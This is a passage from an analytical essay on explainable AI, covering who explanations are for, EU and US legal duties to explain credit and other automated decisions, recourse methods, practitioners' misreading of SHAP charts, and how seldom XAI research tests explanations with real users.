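*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model an even narrower role, in a system that helps people make plans when they can't achieve all their goals. Suppose a parent wants to cook dinner and take the children to a match but only has time for one. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the language model translates the question into formal terms, a planning algorithm works out which goals conflict, and the language model turns the result into an answer such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

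The study recruited 131 participants online. Each had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 activities that had 224 conflicts between them. Every activity was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Sixty-five people picked questions from a fixed menu and got answers from simple templates. The other 66 could type questions to the language model or click on ones it suggested.

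The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5. The published spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 1.8 points for the difference, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Ten people with the language model and nine with the templates found the best plan. The language-model group did rate its explanations as significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions (an average of 11.4, compared with 22.8), partly because one typed question could cover several goals.

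In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them fully. Alternatively, more motivated people may have both asked more questions and planned better.

The researchers checked 100 of the typed or clicked questions and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. Most of the failures led only to an extra request for clarification. The researchers did not measure whether the model's answers correctly summarized what the algorithm had found. A fluent mistake there would do the most damage, because a person could come away with a false explanation even when the software had computed a faithful one.

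The study also casts doubt on the idea that readers' questions will reveal what they need. In a pilot, laypeople often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the language model suggest some. In the main study, 61.7% of the questions came from these suggestions. The algorithm could answer only six types of question, which the researchers had collected before building the tool by asking future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company what they wanted to know.

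A model that explains itself in open conversation wouldn't be limited to a fixed list of questions, but its answers would be hard to compare because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* points out, the interpretation depends on the path the conversation takes. Two loan applicants refused for the same reason could come away with different explanations because they asked different things. That may suit both of them, but it would make it harder for a regulator to tell whether the lender treated them alike. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a summary report at the end of each conversation, which people could check and share. To make the reports comparable, the lender would have to include answers to some of the same questions in every report, even if the applicant hadn't asked them, and someone would have to choose those questions with the regulator in mind.

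## Explanations owed to the people a decision affects

In some cases, the decision itself determines who the explanation is for. When an organisation refuses someone credit, a job or a benefit, many people think it owes that person its reasons, whether or not giving them measurably improves any decision. The idea is older than machine learning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to tell welfare recipients its reasons and hear their response before stopping their payments.

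### Grounds for the duty

One ground for explaining a decision to the person it affects is respect. Giving an applicant the reason for a refusal treats her as someone who can understand it and respond. Another ground is that she can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. If a bank has confused her with someone of the same name who defaulted on a loan, she may be the only person able to spot the mistake, but the bank has to tell her about the default first. Giving reasons also makes officials accountable, because other people can hold them to what they said. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh connects these last two grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need to know an institution's rules both to plan around them and to object afterwards, which she calls "informed self-advocacy".

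CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a think-tank report by Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas, treats explainability as a means to human control and human rights, not as something to protect for its own sake. On that view, an explanation that gives nobody more control has failed, though it may still have been worth giving if explanations are owed out of respect.

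An explanation of the model may be only part of what an organisation owes the people its decisions affect. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish descriptions of how a model reached its output from good reasons for acting on that output. A SHAP list can show a refused borrower that her short time at her address lowered her score, but not that a short stay is a good reason to refuse anyone. The model weighs that input heavily because doing so gave accurate predictions in training, and people chose the training data, the outcome to predict and the balance between different errors. McDermid and colleagues give the example of developers of a self-driving car who accept more false alarms so that the car detects more pedestrians. A lender similarly has to decide how many reliable borrowers to turn away to avoid one default.

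They conclude that a justification has to address those choices, and that people are answerable for them. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas reached a similar conclusion in 2018, and urged developers to document their decisions. This seems right, and it limits what interpretability research can contribute. An applicant could ask a lender why its formula counts years at an address, and analyzing the formula would not answer that question, even if the formula were perfectly readable.

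### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

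The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR but not in Article 22. The recital is part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean no more than a general description of the system. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR does contain this right.

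The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company gave her nothing more, so CK went to court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

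The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should get the data the company had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

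The Court of Justice of the EU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. They reasoned from the main purpose of the right to an explanation, which they held is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

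If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

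The expert had in effect designed an explanation for somebody who could recalculate a score, while the judges had a phone customer in mind. The judges' solution is sensible, but CK still has to rely on others to check what she receives. She had reason to doubt the company's original account because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal, but a false account that did fit would have been much harder for her to catch.

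The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament could not begin until Parliament had agreed its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still applied unchanged in late October.

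### The AI Act's two audiences

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits (Annex III). Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to give the organisations that use it ("deployers") the information they need to interpret its output. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand that the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

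Article 86 applies when a decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the article covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. This difference should matter for a bank whose staff look at a score before refusing a loan. In 2023, CERRE criticised the Commission's original proposal for omitting the right to an explanation.

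Article 86 of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but most of the provisions that would make it work start later. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of the Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 on the general starting date. For Annex III systems, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of their operators. The postponed provisions include Article 13 and a duty to tell people when a deployer uses such a system in decisions about them. Until then, a bank may owe an applicant an explanation even though it does not have to tell her that it used the system, and its supplier does not have to tell the bank how to interpret the output.

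The amended Article 111 may limit the right to an explanation further. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would mean that a private bank using a credit-scoring system from 2025 owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court might read these provisions more generously, but for now someone refused credit by a machine has a much firmer claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

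### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send this "adverse-action notice". The lender must give the principal reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough.

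Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may choose reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. For a simple additive score, the method that uses all applicants gives the same ranking as SHAP with an average baseline. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. The refused borrower in the earlier example could therefore receive a notice that lists only "length of residence" and "late payments", which would be accurate but give her no idea what to do next.

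When Congress added the requirement in 1976, a Senate committee expected it to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. The committee also expected it to show applicants where their credit fell short. These aims call for somewhat different notices. Having to name a bad reason can deter a lender from using it, but an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how much has to change.

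Federal law requires less of employers. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a background report must give her a copy, but doesn't have to tell her what in it counted against her.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must provide | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Applies |
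| The same article, where the organisation claims secrecy | The same organisation | The data protection authority or a court | The information it wants to protect | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | Information for interpreting the output | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally from 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
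| Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Applies |

In CK's case, the GDPR required the firm that calculated the score to provide the explanation, although the phone company was the one that refused the contract. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she would instead ask the phone company. Anyone designing an explanation for the applicant therefore also needs to know who will have to produce it, since a deployer such as the phone company may not have access to the model.

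### Reasons an applicant can act on

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. Research on recourse, meaning the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision, concentrates on the last of these aims. A search for the nearest approved applicant could tell someone to become ten years younger. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu avoided this by having the developer specify what each person can change. Age might be fixed, for example, while the number of qualifications can only go up. For a linear model, they then solve

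minimise cost(a), where x + a gets approval and a is open to this person

Here x is the applicant's current data and a is a set of changes. Integer programming either finds the easiest set of changes that would get the applicant approved or proves that none exists. The proof may be more valuable, because a lender or regulator can use it to count, before the model is used, how many people it would refuse with no way to qualify. Making a model easy to read doesn't prevent such refusals. A rule based only on age and past bankruptcies would be very easy to read, but few of the people it refused could do anything to qualify.

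Cheon and colleagues, whose work appeared at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, applied the idea to the short lists of reasons that lenders send. They give each input a responsiveness score:

responsiveness of an input = share of feasible changes to it that bring approval

Suppose the refused borrower could raise her income by any whole number of thousands from 1 to 10. She needs at least 7.5 thousand more, so 3 of the 10 increases are enough and income scores 0.3. Her past late payment scores 0 because she can't change it. If changing one input forces another to change, the method includes both changes. When there are too many possibilities to check, it samples them at random. If 100 random changes all fail, the true score is unlikely to be above 0.03, since a score that high would produce 100 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

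Applied to a home-equity credit model, this test showed that most SHAP lists contained no input that could be changed alone to gain approval. SHAP chose the wrong inputs in only about a quarter of those cases. In the rest, no single change would have worked. Lists based on responsiveness scores would avoid those mistakes by design, and the lender could also use the scores to identify which applicants to warn that no single change will be enough. To help these applicants, the lender would have to suggest combined changes or build a different model.

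The researchers did not follow any real applicants, so their results depend on their assumptions about what people can change. The score also counts every feasible change equally, although a rise of 10 thousand is usually much harder to achieve than a rise of 1 thousand.

A more basic difficulty is that a list of inputs suited to recourse can be of little use for contesting a decision. The Vienna court's expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into CK's score. Date of birth and sex have a responsiveness of zero, so a lender that listed only responsive inputs would leave them out. But if a woman's sex lowered her score, that is probably the fact she most needs to know, because it could show that the refusal was unlawful. The law entitles applicants to more than advice on how to qualify.

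### When there is nothing left to decide

All this is hard to fit into a framework that values an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. A lender may lawfully refuse an applicant whose data are correct and who can do nothing to qualify. An explanation won't change what happens to her, and it seems to be worth nothing if judged by its effect on her decisions, but both the GDPR and Regulation B would still require the lender to give it.

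A defender of the decision-based view can reply that contesting a refusal is itself a decision. Before reading the explanation, the applicant doesn't know whether her refusal is sound. Suppose that 5 in every 100 refusals are mistaken, that overturning a mistake is worth 1, and that the time and worry of an appeal count as a loss of 0.1. Without an explanation, an appeal would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, so nobody should appeal. If explanations reveal four of the five mistakes and raise no false alarms, four people appeal and each gains 0.9. The explanations are then worth an average of 0.036 per refused applicant, even though the other 96 learn of no grounds for appeal.

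This reply works well for much of the duty. It even fits the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which bases the right to an explanation on the right to contest. American constitutional law has moved in the same direction. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure an agency owes depends partly on how many errors extra safeguards would prevent and how much they would cost.

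But by this calculation, the case for a duty to explain weakens as lenders make fewer mistakes. If only 1 refusal in 1,000 is mistaken, the same explanations are worth 0.00072 per applicant, and a lender could argue that they no longer justify their cost. The duty might itself have lowered the error rate, if having to state reasons made the lender drop the ones it couldn't defend. An experiment that compared applicants with and without explanations at that lender would miss this benefit, because the lender's decisions would already have improved for both groups. Researchers could include it by comparing lenders that have the duty with lenders that don't, but that is a very different study from one that shows people explanations and scores their choices.

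Sometimes contesting the decision is no longer at issue. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefits because of a software error, then restores them with full back pay. She has decided not to complain or sue, and has no further dealings with the agency. Most people would probably still think the agency owes her an account of what went wrong. That obligation doesn't seem to depend on her having some decision left to make, such as whether to trust the agency again. In a related argument, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano's *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) holds that recourse is valuable across a range of possible circumstances, so a person can benefit from having it without ever using it.

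Even if people have a right to an explanation, researchers still need to test whether they can use it. CERRE warns that transparency rules under the GDPR have sometimes turned into box-ticking, and the Court of Justice wants explanations that let people exercise their rights effectively. Researchers could give refused applicants explanations of decisions, some of which contain a planted mistake, and count how many people notice it and appeal. If nobody did, the lender would still owe applicants an explanation and would have to write a better one.

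## What happens when no audience is stated

The law sometimes specifies who an explanation is for, as when a lender must explain a refusal to the borrower. Most interpretability research has no legally specified reader. A new method typically appears as a paper and a free software package, and anyone may use it for anything. Critics such as Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanations made this way risk being of little practical use. But perhaps researchers needn't plan for particular users, because people who can use a tool will adopt it and others will adapt it or leave it alone.

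### Who got the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used explanations. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.

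The explanations mostly went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models and to check models before release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers and three served domain experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people the models made decisions about. The list is a selection, so the proportions mean little, but the interviews as a whole showed the same pattern.

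In one case, engineers ended up using explanations meant for outsiders. An organisation generated counterfactuals so that it could tell people applying for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, when their applications contained errors and how to correct them. But the paper lists engineers as the users. They used the same calculations to compare models by how far an application had to change, on average, before the output changed.

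Some of these problems arise even when an organisation has a clear user in mind. Another organisation, in insurance, wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policies, but it had no workable method for doing so. The calculation was too slow to be practical, and when the organisation let it run, it mostly returned the same few highly unusual drivers, whoever the explanation was for. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data, or found that their models relied on accidental correlations that they would have struggled to defend to a customer.

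Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no good way of deciding why they wanted an explanation, and sometimes treated explainability as a formality. The researchers recommend that an organisation identify who will use the explanation, ask those people what they would need to know to understand, trust or contest an output, and find out what they will do with that information. Some people want a one-off check, while others want to send back corrections that change the model. Once the goals are clear, the organisation should consult the same people again.

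These interviews predate the wide use of chatbots built on large language models. The closest recent comparison is a survey in the 2026 paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. It covers 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods and nine who had used only readable models. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to each question.

| | Used post-hoc methods (34 people) | Used only readable models (9 people) |
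|---|---|---|
| Meant the explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% | 55.6% |
| Meant them for experts in other fields | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| Meant them for non-experts | 29.4% | 11.1% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Chose it for an interface that end users would find friendly | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% | 33.3% |
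| Said the method helped significantly | 44.1% | 77.8% |

Builders were still the most common audience for post-hoc explanations, though half of the respondents also had domain experts in mind. This isn't evidence of a trend since 2020, because the earlier interviews covered who received explanations, while the survey covered who they were meant for. The survey also had only 34 respondents, of whom 24 worked at universities and six in industry. Even if they had been a random sample, the 29.4% who had non-experts in mind would be consistent with a share of about 17% to 46% in the wider population.

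The survey also suggests that having an audience in mind may not change much about how people choose or check their explanations. Most respondents could name an audience when asked, but they were more than twice as likely to choose a method for its convenience as for its interface. Ten of the 34 respondents meant their explanations for non-experts. Only four of the 34 used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct, so at least six of those ten did not.

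All nine people who used only readable models said the models had helped at least moderately, and seven of the nine were writing for domain experts. This fits Rudin's argument for such models. But a gap of this size could easily arise by chance among nine people, and people may choose a readable model because they know an expert will read it.

### Data scientists who misread their own tools

If explanation tools suit builders by default, builders should at least read them correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the study described earlier that compared SHAP with a readable model. They trained models on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and altered the data to introduce problems that data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38,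 the average, as a careless analyst might when ages are missing. They also split federal employees into three categories with different names.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a model with one of the two tools, and answered questions that touched on six problems. Ten of them realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. Only four noticed anything odd about age 38, and only one spotted the duplicate job categories. They found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

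Most of the eleven relied on the tools too much, some because of the tools' reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two people used the tools too little. One of them objected, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." The other started to doubt SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values.

The follow-up survey of 197 data scientists also asked what the chart axes meant. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% described the score axis accurately, and around half didn't understand it at all. About two thirds thought the model was ready for use. People who saw tampered charts, on which the least important inputs appeared to matter most, were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the real ones.

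People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. This could mean that users learn to handle such tools, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The survey took about 44 minutes and used data that wasn't the participants' own, so it can't show what people would learn over months with their own model.

Experience may not protect people from every mistake. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots used the same algorithm and took the same actions, but explained them differently. One gave its reasons in plain English, one only announced each action, and one displayed numbers. Each participant rated all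 three robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how easy they were to understand.

The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible action was. From them, a viewer could learn that the robot rated "left" above "right", but not that a boulder was coming from the right. Both groups still trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons, and people with a background in AI were more inclined to do so. This is compatible with the finding that experienced data scientists read charts better, because a trained person may be both better at reading numbers and more easily impressed by them. Ratings of imaginary robots can't show that anyone would make a worse decision, but they do suggest that designers with AI training are poor judges of how other people will react to numbers, or even of how impressed they should be themselves.

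### How a missing user becomes a poor default

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) attributes the problem to most methods reflecting the point of view of computer and data scientists. Critics call this "inmates running the asylum" because researchers build explanations for themselves. On this account, a researcher with no particular reader in mind adjusts the output until it seems clear, then releases that version, and its settings become the defaults for everyone.

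A chart's scale is a good example. The SHAP charts that Kaur and colleagues used measured each input's contribution in log-odds, a way of expressing probabilities that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. This is convenient for a builder, because on this scale the contributions simply add up to the model's output. But a contribution of +1 doesn't always change the probability by the same amount:

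| Probability before | Probability after a contribution of +1 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

Someone who knows this can allow for it, but a loan officer may wrongly assume that bars of equal length mean equal changes in probability. The axis label "SHAP value" doesn't indicate otherwise. One of the data scientists in the study didn't fully understand the values either, but decided, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

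A practitioner who picks a method because it is easy to implement will probably keep its default settings, and may pass the resulting chart to a colleague in another department. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, most of them data scientists. Several described a "curse of knowledge" that made it hard to tell what their colleagues didn't know. Even when they could tell, they had trouble communicating their findings. A colleague who can't read the chart can judge it by little except the reputation of the tool or the sender. Some will trust it for that reason and others will ignore it.

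The evidence is much better for the later steps than for the first. Researchers have watched people trust or abandon charts they didn't understand, and practitioners admit to choosing methods for convenience. But none of these studies compared the defaults of tools designed with and without a user in mind. The account also needs amending, because the people who misread the charts were data scientists, whom the defaults supposedly suit. The defaults may suit only the specialists who wrote the software. Or the charts may be poor, in which case a better designer could have improved them for everyone without having a particular user in mind.

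With large language models, more organisations stand between the builder and the reader. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten companies on what they needed to know about these models. About half mentioned the decisions behind the model's design, and nearly as many mentioned the reasons for its outputs. Some needs came up in only one group. User experience researchers wanted to know what other teams were doing about the model, while end users wanted to know who had made it.

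One quality-assurance team wanted to know who the customers and end users were so that it could test for social biases that might affect them, but it couldn't get this information from its place in the supply chain. Telling such a team to name the user is not enough, because somebody else has to give it access to that information.

Asking users what they need has limits too. Several people who deployed AI systems told Balayn and colleagues that they didn't know what harm the systems might do, and so didn't know what to ask about. The results also cover very few end users. Every end user wanted to know who made the model, and nobody else did. Only 2% of participants wanted to know this, so the analysis must have included just one or two end users.

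### Users nobody planned for

The best counterexample to the critics is the idea behind SHAP. Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way of dividing the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Machine learning hardly existed then, and he had no user of it in mind. By 2020, Shapley values were the most common kind of feature attribution in the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues studied, and one organisation was producing them for staff who decided on loans. Shapley could not have named those staff or their decisions if he had been required to state a user and a decision first.

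But adoption doesn't prove that the explanations helped. The organisations whose users were loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators evaluated their attributions by "completeness", which requires the numbers to add up to the output they explain. An attribution can pass this test without improving loan decisions.

The organisation that explained credit models also showed how an explanation can mislead a new reader. It turned attributions into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which customer support staff could use to explain decisions to people. In this format, the refused loan applicant in the earlier example would be told that her address history decided 56% of the outcome, her late payment 31% and her income 13%. She might reasonably conclude that income hardly matters, although a raise of 7.5 thousand would get her the loan.

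Users are more positive than this example might suggest. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 people said post-hoc methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that people can be enthusiastic about a method while misusing it, as were the data scientists who misread SHAP. Still, it seems unlikely that so many people were mistaken about their own projects.

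Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without AI training both valued explanations in ways the designers hadn't intended. Researchers who study how people use technology call this "appropriation", and some encourage designers to leave room for it. A tool designed narrowly for one user might leave less room. Appropriation also has risks, since people may find unwarranted reassurance in a column of numbers.

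Inside companies, people often adapt explanations through conversation. Hong and colleagues describe three roles: builders, who make the model; "breakers", who look for its faults using their knowledge of the business, the field or the law; and consumers, who act on its output. Builders consult breakers before building a model, for example about which inputs make sense for judging credit, and again while testing it. A doctor working in data science described feedback meetings about every three weeks. A method with no stated audience can gain one in such a company, because someone will tell the builder when a chart makes no sense, and the builder can draw another.

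*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2020 workshop on explanations for outsiders, attended by 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. They discussed a hypothetical tool that screens applications to rent an apartment and explains its refusals. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to learn from the explanations and apply more successfully next time, while already disadvantaged applicants went on being refused. This was only a prediction, but it identifies a weakness in the idea that users can work out for themselves which explanations suit them, because those who manage to may be the people who already have time, knowledge or a colleague to ask.

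A language model might give the others some of that help. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by a language model affect people's perceived understanding of XAI charts and perceived trust. Both measures are useful, but the data scientists who rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 had missed most of the planted problems. To find out whether readers are better off, a study would also have to test what they can do with the chart.

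### An experiment on naming the user

Existing projects make it hard to tell whether leaving the audience unstated does harm, because teams that name a user may also be more careful or have more money. An experiment could avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams are told the audience. Suppose many small teams each have two weeks to explain the refusals of the same credit model, using the same explanation software. Half learn only that the explanation should be good, while the rest learn that it is for refused applicants who must decide whether to appeal, reapply or look elsewhere.

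The researchers would then give the explanations to refused applicants and score their choices. They would also give them to a group that neither set of teams had heard about, such as staff who handle complaints. Some readers in each group would see an explanation once, while others would use it for a month and could question the team that made it.

The competing accounts predict different results. If stating the user matters, applicants should do better with explanations from the teams that knew about them, even after a month. If users can work out for themselves how to use an explanation, any initial gap should close as they practice and ask questions. If naming one user makes a tool too narrow, the complaints staff should do better with explanations from the teams that had no audience in mind. And if current methods can't supply what applicants need, as in the insurance case, neither set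 of explanations will help them much.

Such a study would be expensive because it would need many teams. All the readers of one explanation depend on the same team, so adding readers would help less than adding teams. With 20 teams in each half, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more between team averages. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take more than 60 teams in each half. A cheaper experiment could change a single default, for example by showing loan officers the same contributions either in log-odds or as changes in probability. It would test only one of the steps between leaving the user unstated and a bad decision, but researchers could randomise individual readers instead of teams, and a few hundred loan officers might be enough.

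## Which people explanations have been tested on

Most researchers test an explanation on a substitute rather than try to recruit, for example, a few hundred loan officers. The substitute may be a person who is easier to find, an easier task, a rating, a formula or, recently, a language model playing the user. Much of the dispute over naming a user is about whether these tests reveal anything about the person the explanation is for.

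*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted tests of explanations into three levels, and many later researchers adopted the scheme.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example for the refused loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Give refused applicants the explanation and record what they do next |
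| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Ask crowd workers to guess the lender's decisions from the explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Nothing; a formula scores the explanation | Count how many inputs a counterfactual changes |

If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, Doshi-Velez and Kim think the best test is to have doctors diagnose patients with it, preferably compared with an explanation written by a person. They recommend simplified tasks for more general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. They consider metrics most appropriate once tests with people have shown that the property being measured matters. They also allow metrics for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

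Human-grounded evaluation usually changes both the people and the task. If a result with crowd workers doesn't hold for loan officers, it is hard to know which change was responsible.

### How often researchers test people at all

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part, such as "user interview". They read these 253 papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation with people. That is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

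The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search required "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". It didn't include "participants" or "user study", perhaps the most common name for such an experiment. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Those 607 alone would be 3.3% of 18,254. Nora Smith, who worked on the Scopus search, says in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article that it should be easy to tell whether a paper used human evaluators, "but it gets messy real fast". She and her colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

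Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That 12% error rate could badly distort the 11% figure, though the model may have made fewer mistakes on a question as simple as whether a paper included a user study. An earlier review of about 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five included a user study. Suh and colleagues cite that figure, as does *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022).

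These estimates differ partly because an abstract may not mention a user study reported in the paper, and partly because they cover different sets of papers. The Scopus search covered every field, presumably including many papers that only apply an existing method to new data. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Any estimate from a few percent to a fifth seems defensible, depending on which papers one counts.

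These figures don't show how many papers should have tested their explanations on people, since some papers don't claim to help anybody. More worryingly, 109 of the 237 relevant papers with a phrase about human testing in the title or abstract contained no such test. In some, the researchers had only compared their output with labels that people had provided earlier. In others, they argued that their method was explainable by design and didn't need testing.

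### Broad conclusions from narrow samples

The existing user studies also have problems. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers they examined didn't compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Most also lacked what another team would need to repeat the study, and used participants and settings unlike those in real use. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't give the number of participants. Many relied on college students, and several had only two or three domain experts. Many evaluations asked people little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

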